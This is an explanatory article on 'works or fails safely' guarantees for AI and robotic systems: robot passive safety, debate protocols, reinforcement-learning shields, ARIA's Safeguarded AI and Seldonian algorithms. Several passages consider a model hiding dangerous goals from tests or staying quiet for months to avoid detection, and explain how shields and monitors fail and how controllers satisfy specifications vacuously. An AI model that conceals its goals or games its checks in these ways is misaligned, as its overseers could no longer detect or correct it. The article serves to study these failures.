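# Disjunctive safety guarantees: what "it works or it fails safely" promises, and how to test it

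## What an either-or safety claim says

An either-or safety guarantee is a claim that at least one of two stated outcomes will hold. In the most common case, a system either does its job or fails without hurting anyone. A train that halts when its equipment fails is a familiar example. Logicians call a claim of this form a disjunction and its two outcomes disjuncts, or more plainly, branches. Researchers and companies now make such claims about artificial intelligence, largely because they cannot promise outright that an AI system will do the right thing.

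Nobody can prove that a robot driving across a room where people are walking will never be in a collision, since a person may walk into it while it is standing still. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a computer theorem prover to prove a weaker property called passive safety. It guarantees that if a collision happens, the robot has already stopped.

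AI debate aims for a similar guarantee about answers. Two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, often a person, in the hope that either an answer is right or the opponent can expose the error. In the version that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses, one system goes through a long computation and states a probability for each step. Its opponent either lets the step pass or stops the debate to dispute the probability. If the opponent disputes it, the judge rules on that probability alone instead of the whole computation. If the opponent never stops the debate, the first system wins.

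A claim can also concern a model as a whole. A corrigible AI model accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers, without resisting or manipulating them. A developer who cannot prove that a model is corrigible may still claim that either it is corrigible or tests will show it is not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes a similar argument about hidden goals. Tests had found no evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, consistently pursued dangerous goals, and the company judged the model very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the tests.

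### Success, safe failure and harmful failure

In the robot example, a run is one attempt at one task. A run can end in success, safe failure or harmful failure. In a safe failure, the system does not do its task but causes no harm of the kind the guarantee covers. Harmful failures are the ones the guarantee is meant to rule out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the same distinction between a train that halts, which is a safe failure, and one that crashes. They add that even a safe failure causes some loss, because someone has to take the train out of service.

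The probabilities of the three endings, p(success), p(safe) and p(harm), add up to 1. The guarantee is that p(harm) ≤ ε, where ε is a small number that the claimant names. The remaining probability can be split in any way between success and safe failure.

Suppose a buyer allows harm in at most 0.1% of runs. Three systems each make 10,000 runs, so each may cause harm in at most ten. This example treats the observed rates as the true long-run rates.

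| System | Successes | Safe stops | Harms | Harm rate | Within 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,900 | 95 | 5 | 0.05% | Yes |
| B | 100 | 9,895 | 5 | 0.05% | Yes |
| C (never acts) | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | Yes |

All three systems satisfy the guarantee, and C, which is useless, has the lowest rate of harm per run, the only quantity the guarantee limits. A and B have the same rate of harm per run, but a buyer who needs 9,900 finished tasks can get them from A with five harms. Getting as many from B would take 990,000 runs and cause 495 harms, if its rates stayed the same. A bound on harm per run therefore doesn't bound harm per useful result, which can be much higher when a system often gives up.

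Real counts are messier because someone has to decide how to classify each run. *DiMuRe* (2026), a robotics paper, tallies successes and safety stops separately for a model that controls a robot. In 40 undisturbed tasks, the model succeeded 39 times and made no safety stops. In 40 further tasks, the experimenters planned to move a receptacle partway through, and did so in 22. Across all 40, the model succeeded 36 times and made one safety stop. Under the paper's stated rule, which is sensible, a run that ended in a safety stop counted as unsuccessful even if the objects had ended up where they belonged. But three runs in the second set were neither successes nor safety stops, and the tally doesn't show whether they were harmless.

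Theorists who study procedures for checking answers describe the difference between A and C with two standard terms, soundness and completeness. A procedure is sound if what it accepts is right, or safe, up to a stated error. It is complete if it accepts what deserves acceptance, so it cannot meet its guarantee by rejecting everything. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines a numerical error for each in debate. Soundness error is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim wins, whatever its dishonest defender does. Completeness error is an upper limit on the chance that a true claim with an honest defender loses, whatever the opponent does. Both limits hold only against dishonest defenders and opponents with a fixed amount of computing time and a fixed number of queries. Applied to a system's runs, soundness limits harmful failures and completeness limits safe failures.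 System C, viewed as a checker that rejects every proposed action, is perfectly sound but not at all complete.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that its debate protocol is complete only if a condition called stability holds, which roughly means that small errors in the answers to subquestions don't significantly change the final answer. Soundness doesn't require stability, so people can use the protocol safely without knowing whether it holds, though the protocol may fail to judge some questions accurately even when both debaters know the answer.

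### The logic of "or"

"A or B" is a weaker claim than A alone or B alone, because it rules out only the case in which both are false. Proving either part is enough to prove it, though a proof of it may not establish either part individually. An engineer who shows that a robot always stops in time has also shown that it "arrives or stops", so that claim does not guarantee that the robot ever arrives.

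Many either-or claims do not contain the word "or". "If A then G" is the same claim as "not A, or G", since each excludes exactly one case, the one where A is true and G false. *SafeGuardPF* (2016), another paper on mobile robots, writes passive safety as

v ≠ 0 → d > 0,

where v is the robot's speed and d its distance to the closest obstacle. If the robot is moving, it is not touching anything. Put as a disjunction: the robot is standing still, or it is not touching anything. A robot with a dead battery satisfies the formula for ever. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that a requirement holds only because the situation it covers never arises.

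The assumptions behind a proof can be translated the same way. Mitsch and colleagues prove passive safety for robots that behave like their mathematical model, in which obstacles may move in any way up to a known top speed. So either some assumption is false or the robot is passively safe. The first branch is not a safe failure, because if something crosses the room faster than the assumed top speed, the theorem guarantees nothing about what happens next. A reader who wants to know what a guarantee excludes has to look for these unstated branches as well as the stated ones.

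It is also possible to know that "A or B" is true without knowing which of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* introduces its subject with a well-known example, a proof that there are irrational numbers a and b (numbers that no fraction of whole numbers can express) for which a^b is rational. If √2^√2 is rational, then a = b = √2 works. If it is irrational, then a = √2^√2 and b = √2 work, because a^b = √2^(√2·√2) = √2^2 = 2, which is rational. One of the two pairs must work, but the proof doesn't establish which. A separate and much harder theorem shows that √2^√2 is irrational, so the second pair is the right one.

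Classical mathematicians accept this proof because they take "P or Q" to mean "it is contradictory that both P and Q be false". Constructive mathematicians are stricter and require a proof of P or a proof of Q. The mathematician Hermann Weyl complained that proofs of the looser kind "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". For safety, people nearly always want a guarantee in the strict sense, but they often don't have one. An operator who knows that the robot has finished or stopped must also know which before deciding whether to send someone to fetch it.

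### Claims about runs and claims about systems

The robot claim, "Every run succeeds or fails safely," covers many events, so the robot can succeed on Monday and stop safely on Tuesday. The claim about Claude, "Either this system is good, or a test will show that it is not," is about a single system, and one branch or the other holds for that system throughout.

One can check a per-run claim by making more runs and sorting them, but it also matters whether the bound holds on average or for every kind of input. System A's five harms may have occurred at random, or they may all have come from one rare type of task on which A does harm every time. In the second case the average is still 0.05%, but a user who needs that task faces near-certain harm. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has an average guarantee, with no proof that the judge can tell which debater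 is correct on every question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves a worst-case guarantee for a newer protocol that covers the same class of sufficiently stable problems.

More runs help much less with a per-system claim. If a bad model passes the test, its overseers will wrongly trust it in every later run, not just one in 10,000. Even 10,000 runs without incident are weak evidence if the model is waiting to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle decide that it can't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months after release, in which case its good record would not be sufficient evidence. The company thinks this is very unlikely for models at or below the frontier of early 2026, because it expects that earlier, clumsier failures would have given warning.

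A per-system claim requires the rate at which the test misses bad systems and a rough estimate of how common bad systems are. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 models have dangerous goals, and the test misses one in five of those but never flags a harmless model. Then 20 dangerous models pass along with 900 harmless ones, and a model that has passed is dangerous with probability 20/920, about 2%. If the test misses nine in ten, 90 dangerous models pass, and the probability is 90/990, about 9%, close to the 10% it would be with no test. Anthropic's case rests on corresponding claims: that its training is relatively unlikely to produce such goals, that the assessment found none, and that the model very probably could not have hidden them. The company does not consider any one of these enough by itself.

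A test that flags every model as dangerous also satisfies the either-or claim, much as C does. Every model is then good or flagged, but the flags don't show which models are dangerous.

### Four questions for any such claim

The inequality p(harm) ≤ ε leaves four questions open: how large the leftover risk is, how often the system uses its fallback, whether the fallback is in fact safe, and whether anyone can tell which branch occurred.

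The leftover risk is ε, and it needs a numerical value. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, make "How good does it have to be?" one of their main questions for AI developers. The answer depends on the harm, since risk is severity multiplied by frequency. Engineers of computer-controlled critical systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. The 0.1% in the example is a million times looser, which might be acceptable for a vacuum cleaner if failure means bumping into a chair. Some theorems give a bound whose size depends on quantities that nobody has yet measured. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that the probability of violating any of its safety criteria, such as shutting down when asked, stays bounded if the agent has learned its values and makes its plans to within a small error. The size of the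 bound for a given agent depends on the size of that error. A bound can also hold for one step and fail for a whole conversation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lets a person accept a model's answer only after checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. It requires that limit to hold after every possible dialogue history, because the model's answers can influence which questions come next.

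When a system gives up on the task, it falls back by stopping, refusing, asking a person or switching to a simpler controller. The fallback rate, the share of cases in which this happens, is about 1% for A, 99% for B and 100% for C. A shield, which checks each action an agent proposes and replaces those it counts as unsafe, could likewise meet its guarantee by replacing nearly every action. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved separately that their safe robot can still reach waypoints and pass intersections. Their logic distinguishes statements true of all runs, which they use for safety, from statements true of at least one run, which they use for progress towards a goal. Requiring a progress statement of this kind rules out C but not B, which reaches its goal in one run out of a hundred.

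Whether a fallback is safe depends on where it happens. A passively safe robot may stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it, and the formula for passive safety still holds when they collide. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove a stricter property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to brake. Bloomfield and Rushby write that hazards are by definition in a system's environment, so it makes no sense to call a mechanism safe without saying where it will operate. A halted train is safe as long as the signals keep the next train off its track. In *Failing Gracefully* (2026), Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues propose estimating how likely a household robot is to hit a person, a pet or an object when its software crashes or a motor fails, and how bad the result would be, so that the robot can take its own possible breakdown into account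 when planning its movements. If safe failure is measured this way, some of the 95 safe stops in A's row might have to move one column to the right.

Telling the branches apart is easy when the safe failure is a stopped robot. It is harder in a debate where the opponent never objected, because the record looks the same whether there was no error or the opponent missed one. A model that passes its tests because it is harmless may also look just like one that passes because it hides its goals. In such cases nobody can fill in the table for a real system, least of all the column for harms.

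## Proofs about shields that block unsafe actions

A shield replaces an agent's unsafe actions, so an engineer can program the agent to "succeed or fail safely" and, under the right conditions, prove that it will. Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Without a shield, such a program will try harmful actions along with useful ones.

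### Building a shield

To prove anything about a shield, one needs a mathematical description of the world, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. For example, if a robot's state is its position in a building, "step left" might move it left with probability 0.9 and make it slip forward with probability 0.1. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history, and it may choose at random.

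Imagine a robot that can be in a corridor, on a landing, on an icy ramp or in a pit. On the ramp, every action carries some risk of sliding into the pit. From the landing, the robot can step onto the ramp or back into the corridor, where it can stay. An engineer builds the shield as follows:

1. Mark the pit as a bad state.
2. Remove every state in which all the available actions have some chance of leading to a bad or removed state. This removes the ramp.
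3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to remove. The landing stays, because the robot can step back from it. The remaining states are those from which the robot can avoid the pit for ever.
4. In each remaining state, allow only actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state. On the landing, this rules out stepping onto the ramp.
5. Whenever the agent proposes a blocked action, substitute an allowed one.

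Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought this method to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), the source of the classical theorem about shields. If the robot starts in one of the remaining states, the shield is both safe and maximally permissive. The robot never reaches a bad state, whatever the agent proposes, and the shield never changes the actions of a policy that was already perfectly safe.

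Every remaining state has at least one allowed action, because step 2 would otherwise have removed it, and allowed actions lead only to remaining states. The robot therefore never leaves the set, which proves safety. A blocked action has some chance of leading to a removed state, and from there every policy has some chance of ending in the pit. So no perfectly safe policy takes a blocked action, which proves permissiveness.

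The theorem needs a safe starting state and a correct model. A train shows what happens when either is missing. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use one that must stop before a point e on the track. If the train is at position x with speed v and can brake at a rate B, it can stop in time exactly when

x + v²/2B ≤ e.

A train moving at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs 200 metres to stop. Before allowing the train to accelerate, the shield must also account for the distance it covers until the next control decision and the extra speed it gains. If the train accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared and the controller decides once a second, the total is about 230 metres. With between 200 and 230 metres left, the shield overrides acceleration with braking. With less than 200 metres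 left, the shield has no safe action to substitute, so switching it on at that point can't help.

If the rails are wet and the true braking rate is 0.8, the train needs 250 metres to stop. A shield designed for dry rails may not brake until 200 metres remain, so the train could overshoot by 50 metres. The proof is still correct, but it only covers a train that brakes at the dry-rail rate assumed in the model.

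### Allowing some risk

A classical shield blocks any action with even a tiny chance of eventual harm, so it can end up blocking nearly everything. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested one in a simulated corridor with slippery squares and a pit. An agent trained only for reward fell into the pit in 12.5% of runs. The classical shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's proposed actions. For someone willing to accept a 20% risk, none of those actions needed blocking, because the unshielded agent was already under that limit.

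One remedy is to limit the total probability of ever reaching a bad state and allow any policy that stays within that limit. Many practical shields try to do this by assessing each action separately, based on the risk it adds or the risk that remains afterwards, but this can let the total exceed the limit.

Suppose the limit is 20%, and a robot has to pass three places. The third carries an unavoidable 10% risk. At each of the first two, the robot can take a safe path or a shortcut with a 10% risk. At the first place, the shield calculates that a robot taking the shortcut can still keep its total risk to 1 − 0.9² = 19% by taking the safe path at the second, so it allows the shortcut. If the robot survives, the shield repeats the calculation at the second place but counts only the risk still ahead. It gets 19% again and allows the second shortcut. But a robot that takes both shortcuts has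 a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which is over the limit.

Shields can also fail because they don't look far enough ahead. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) simulated a crossroads where the agent commits to one of two roads for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but carries a risk of slipping at each step. With a shield that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, 40.1% of episodes under the trained policy were unsafe, the same rate as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the rate was zero.

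If the shield keeps a record of past risk, it can let a robot take the second shortcut only if the robot did not take the first. This solves the problem in the two-shortcut example, but not in general.

### The impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues proved that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive, even if the shield has a perfect model and a complete record of the current run. Their example has only five states.

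From the start, chance sends the agent to a left room or a right room with probability 0.5 each. In either room, the agent can take a safe action, which ends the run harmlessly, or a risky action, which always leads to a bad state. The limit on reaching a bad state is 0.5. Leaving aside policies that choose at random, there are four possibilities:

| In the left room | In the right room | Probability of a bad state | Within the limit? |
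|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Risky | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Risky | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risky | Risky | 1 | No |

A maximally permissive shield must not interfere with the first three policies. Because of the second policy, it has to allow the risky action in the left room, and because of the third, it has to allow that action in the right room. When an agent follows the fourth policy, the shield has the same information in the left room as it would with the second policy, and the same information in the right room as it would with the third. It therefore has to allow the risky action in both rooms, and the agent reaches a bad state every time. Blocking the action in either room would also interfere with a policy that was within the limit.

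The difficulty is that a total probability depends on what the agent would do in both rooms, while any single run visits only one. This doesn't matter when the limit is zero, because one risky action anywhere is enough to make a policy unsafe. So the classical theorem has no exact counterpart once some harm is acceptable.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues also define shields that give up part of one guarantee or the other. The optimistic shield works as if the agent had behaved as safely as possible on all the paths it did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken on the current path, weighting each step by the probability of getting that far. When an action would push the total past the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the two rooms, a risky action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit,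 so the shield allows it in either room. The shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it lets the fourth policy reach a bad state every time.

The pessimistic shield works as if the agent had done the worst possible thing everywhere else. The agent has to build up enough credit for safe behaviour before it may take a risk. In the example, the risky action earns no credit in either room, so the shield blocks it in both. This shield is always safe, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as a classical shield. The optimistic shield was no better than an existing shield that evaluates actions one at a time.

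Between the two are saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional policy. One allows the risky action only in the left room, another allows it only in the right room, and a third allows it half the time in each. The safety requirement doesn't determine which of these to use, so someone has to decide in advance where the agent may take risks.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no way of finding one. They can, however, build a series of shields that gets closer and closer to one. They start with a classical shield and go through a log of the agent's past choices, adding permission for each choice if the enlarged shield is still safe. The order matters because allowing a useless risk early may make it unsafe to allow a useful one later.

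The same procedure works while the agent is running, but a newly allowed choice can't take effect until the next episode. In the two-room example, if new permissions took effect immediately, the shield would allow the risky action in the left room on runs that went left and in the right room on runs that went right. Each updated shield would be safe, but the agent would still reach a bad state on every run.

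The table gives the results for agents trained only for reward, with a risk limit of 20%. In the shield columns, the first figure is the probability of reaching a bad state, and the second is the share of actions the shield let through.

| Task | No shield | Classical shield | Step-by-step shield | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2.0% | 12.5%; 73.5% | 12.5%; 96.8% |
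| Battery management | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; about 100% | 9.7%; 90.8% |
| Drone delivery, smaller map | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; about 100% | 20.0%; 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, larger map | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 20.0%; 74.3% |

In two of the four tasks, the step-by-step shield did practically nothing and broke the limit. On the larger drone map it had less risk and fewer interventions than the log-based shield, but nobody could have relied on that beforehand. For an agent that flew the smaller map at random, the log-based shield ended up no more permissive than the classical shield. In most cases the log-based shields came close to their best permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data. The largest model had about 87,000 states.

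### When the probabilities are unknown

All these results assume the transition probabilities are known. In practice someone has to estimate them, and a shield that treats an estimate as exact may allow actions that are too risky. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval and designs the shield for the worst combination of probabilities within those intervals.

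The intervals can be wide. If an action has never led to the pit in 10 trials, a standard 95% interval for the probability that it does still extends up to about 31%. After 1,000 such trials, it extends up to about 0.4%. The upper end never reaches zero, however many trials are run, so the method also requires knowing which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability that a possible transition can have.

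Their shield also requires the agent to declare a risk budget along with each proposed action. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted risk, and at each step it declares how much budget it assigns to each possible next state. Even in the worst case, the average of these amounts may not exceed the agent's remaining budget. In the two-room example, an agent that wants to take the risky action on the left must assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. If it then arrives in the right room, the shield blocks the risky action there. This declaration gives the shield the information it lacked in the impossibility proof, which covers only shields that receive the history and the proposed action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can therefore prove that their shield is safe and, under some technical conditions, that the agent loses little or none of the reward a safe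 policy could earn on the estimated model.

The guarantee depends on the intervals containing the true probabilities, which the experiments required with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to the system rather than to individual runs, so if the intervals for a particular shield are wrong, they are wrong on every run, and the theorem then puts no limit on the harm. A 1% risk limit at 95% confidence is therefore much weaker than a 1% risk limit that is certain to hold.

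In simulated media streaming, grid and Pacman tasks, shields based on single estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate, while the robust shields met it. In one version of Pacman, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no robust shield could be built. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to detect rare failures, so the theorem is better evidence for these shields than the experiment is.

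Collecting samples beforehand doesn't help if the sampling itself is dangerous, so Brorholt and colleagues update the shield while the agent learns. If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The robust shield is more cautious, but it can keep blocking a safe action because the agent never tries it and so never collects the data that would show it is safe. They therefore made 5% of the agent's actions random and exempted these from the shield, so the shield doesn't prevent unsafe actions among that 5% during training.

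By default, their shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with an estimated probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest available. Unlike stopping a train, taking the safest available action may still be quite dangerous. In a simulation of an aircraft avoiding another, the shield used this fallback most of the time, and about 8% of the final policies' episodes were unsafe. The robust shield kept the agent on an imperfect route that looked safe mainly because the agent had explored it more than the alternatives.

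In another task, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well. Extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

The adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues comes with a firmer guarantee. In their train example, the exact braking response is unknown, so the shield uses noisy measurements of the train's actual acceleration to narrow the bounds on its braking rate. If the guaranteed rate is at first only 0.7 metres per second squared, the shield must reserve 286 metres for braking at 20 metres per second. If later measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.93, it needs only 215 metres. Each update uses up part of a fixed allowance for statistical error, and when the allowance runs out, the bounds stop changing. The agent may choose which measurements to use, but only before seeing their values,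 so that it can't pick those that happen to favour a looser shield. Feng and colleagues prove that a whole run is safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the allowance, provided the real environment matches the assumptions in the shield's specification, such as the form of the braking equation and of the noise.

### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumptions

All these theorems hold only if the environment behaves as assumed, so each has an unstated branch in which that assumption fails. So far the environment has caused the failure, but a system can also cause it.

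This problem is well known in reactive synthesis, where a program constructs a controller from a logical specification. Suppose a delivery robot has the specification "If the lift keeps returning to the ground floor, the robot keeps delivering parcels." A robot that parks in the lift doorway for ever satisfies this without delivering anything, because the lift never returns and the "if" part is false. The synthesis program can correctly produce this controller, since it only has to find one that makes the specification true.

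Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues discussed possible repairs in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014). They argued that a controller should be correct when the assumptions hold and do as much as it can when they fail. It should also keep trying when it can't guarantee success, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions where possible. Each existing method they reviewed fell short on at least one of these goals.

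Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck turned part of this into a precise requirement in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019). The controller must always leave the environment able to fulfil the assumptions made about it. The robot may then stand in the doorway while it unloads, but not for ever. Their algorithm finds such controllers for a widely used class of specifications, in which some events must keep happening provided that others do. Its worst-case running time grows no faster than that of the usual method. The requirement covers assumptions that something will keep happening, such as the lift's return, but not assumptions that a single event can break, such as a top speed for pedestrians.

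A learning agent behind a shield can break the proof's assumptions even if they were specified well. If the shield's model underestimates the danger in some part of the world, the shield will allow risky actions there that it would block elsewhere. If those actions earn high reward, training will draw the agent towards the places where the model is wrong. A model that is accurate on average may therefore be much less accurate where the agent spends its time.

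### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for protecting people from very capable AI systems with something like a shield. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that lets the AI's output through only with a proof that the output meets the specification in the model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a plan to build such a "gatekeeper" with money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. AI systems would help human experts write the model and would search for the proofs, and a small, formally verified program would check them. Dalrymple argued for the plan on the grounds that testing covers only a finite set of situations, and users can put an AI system into situations that no tester thought of.

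Critics accept that this can work for a well-understood machine. They doubt that anybody can write an adequate model or specification for something such as a system that talks to people, since that would require a mathematical account of when a sentence manipulates someone. They object that proponents cite general AI systems to show that the approach is important, but closed domains such as railways to show that it is feasible. They also argue that a model loose enough to be certainly true of an open setting will be too loose to prove anything useful.

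Proponents reply that a model can be imprecise as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it rules out can't happen. A model that only guarantees that a temperature stays below 50 degrees may be enough. One of their examples is a new virus. Predicting how ill it would make someone is hopeless, but a laboratory might be able to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. A rule that blocks every DNA sequence without such a proof would also block some useful gene therapies. The pessimistic shield has the same drawback, and critics are right that it may be severe in some cases.

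To handle errors in the model, proponents would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler, more cautious controller when the two diverge. The guarantee applies only to the model, so checking the model as the system runs is sensible, even though some critics object that a real guarantee would make the monitor unnecessary. The monitor helps only if the divergence appears before the harm and the cautious controller can still recover. Proponents also suggest proving safety for short periods, after which the system must obtain a new proof or shut down.

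Much of the disagreement about open settings goes away once the scope is clear. Some leading proponents recommend the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and software, but don't consider it promising for chatbots. They expect many narrow applications to add up to broad protection. The research on shields gives some support to both sides, because it shows that guarantees about harm are possible with uncertain models, but only in simple settings, such as a train on a track or a drone on a grid. Nobody has a comparable model of a conversation, and even in these simple settings the robust method used up to 20,000 samples for each state and action.

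Dalrymple originally planned to demonstrate gatekeepers in areas such as grid balancing and clinical trials, to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind them. In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. In an interview that month, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI was advancing faster than expected and many of the capabilities this team was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned call for applications in systems that control physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

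In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million intended for machine learning has gone to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a total of £59 million, of which £22 million pays for eight projects on whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The programme's possible applications still include grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

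These changes move the first demonstrations to the area where modelling the world is least difficult, since a program's code, unlike a power grid, is already a formal object. ARIA does not give this as a reason for any of the changes. Even with code, someone has to specify what "secure" means and what an attacker can do. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, is partly about helping people check these.

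## Proofs about learners that may decline to answer or act

A shield needs a model of the world. A learner that has only data can't always find a safe solution, because there may be too little data or it may come from conditions that no longer hold. Several theories of learning therefore allow the learner to decline. Their guarantees differ mainly in what limits, if any, they place on declining. Some let the learner decline without limit, others require it to answer under stated conditions, and a few quantify how much loss answering or declining may cause.

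### Limits on average cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning has no second branch. It uses a constrained Markov decision process, which adds costs to the rewards of an ordinary MDP. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d.

If a run costs 1 when it causes harm and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is p(harm), and d has the same role as ε. When costs vary in size, a limit on expected cost does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. Suppose d is £1,000 of damage per run. One delivery robot scrapes a wall on every run, causing £1,000 of damage each time. Another does no damage in 999 runs out of 1,000 but starts a fire in the other, causing £1 million of damage. Both robots comply because their damage averages £1,000 per run.

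If losses are never negative, the limit does restrict disasters somewhat, since a loss of 1,000 can occur in at most one run in 1,000. But it also allows a fire ten times as bad to happen a tenth as often, and a buyer who considers any fire intolerable may not want that trade-off.

Negative harm scores remove even this protection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing training method for language models, Safe RLHF, which makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping their average harm score at or below zero. A second model, trained on people's judgements of which answers are more harmful, assigns the scores. Harmless answers can score below zero, so ninety-nine answers at −1 would offset one at +99.

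Another approach is to limit the probability of a violation, not the average cost. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on designing controllers, defines a solution as acceptable if, with confidence at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of scenarios end in a safety violation or a reward below a declared minimum. The robot that starts fires then passes only if ε is at least 0.1%, however well it performs on its other runs.

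### "No Solution Found"

A learner may have too little data to tell whether any policy meets a limit. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed that it should then be able to return "No Solution Found". They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user chooses a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as unacceptable, and a tolerance δ. If a(D) is what algorithm a returns when trained on data D, the requirement is

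Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

"No Solution Found" counts as acceptable, so with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns either a solution that meets the constraint or no solution.

A typical Seldonian algorithm works in three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below zero, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

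The split matters because a candidate chosen to look good on certain data will usually look better on those data than it is.

The choice of bound largely determines how often the algorithm declines. Suppose the constraint is that at most 0.1% of runs cause harm, δ is 5%, and the candidate has caused no harm in 1,000 test runs. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes very few assumptions, gives an upper bound on the harm rate of √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9%. This is above the 0.1% limit, so the algorithm has to decline. It would need about 1.5 million harmless runs to accept. With a bound designed for yes-or-no outcomes, it would need only about 3,000.

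Many of these algorithms instead use Student's t-test, which needs less data but assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve. That assumption can fail badly for rare harms. If 1,000 runs contain no harm, the measured variation is zero, so the t-test's upper bound on the harm rate is also zero. A candidate that causes harm in 0.2% of runs, twice the limit, has a 13.5% chance of causing no harm in 1,000 runs and passing, although the user asked for no more than 5%. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

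One test of Seldonian algorithms used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between the sexes within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the task was to improve a rule for insulin doses without increasing low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial rule after one to five months of data. The constraint in that experiment was an average, so it would not rule out a dosing rule that was better on most days and much worse on a few.

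An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the requirement. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), acknowledges this and leaves it to the designer to give such an algorithm a low score for usefulness. It also notes that declining makes sense only if the user has an existing option to return to, such as the current treatment. If someone has to make a new decision, the approach may not be usable.

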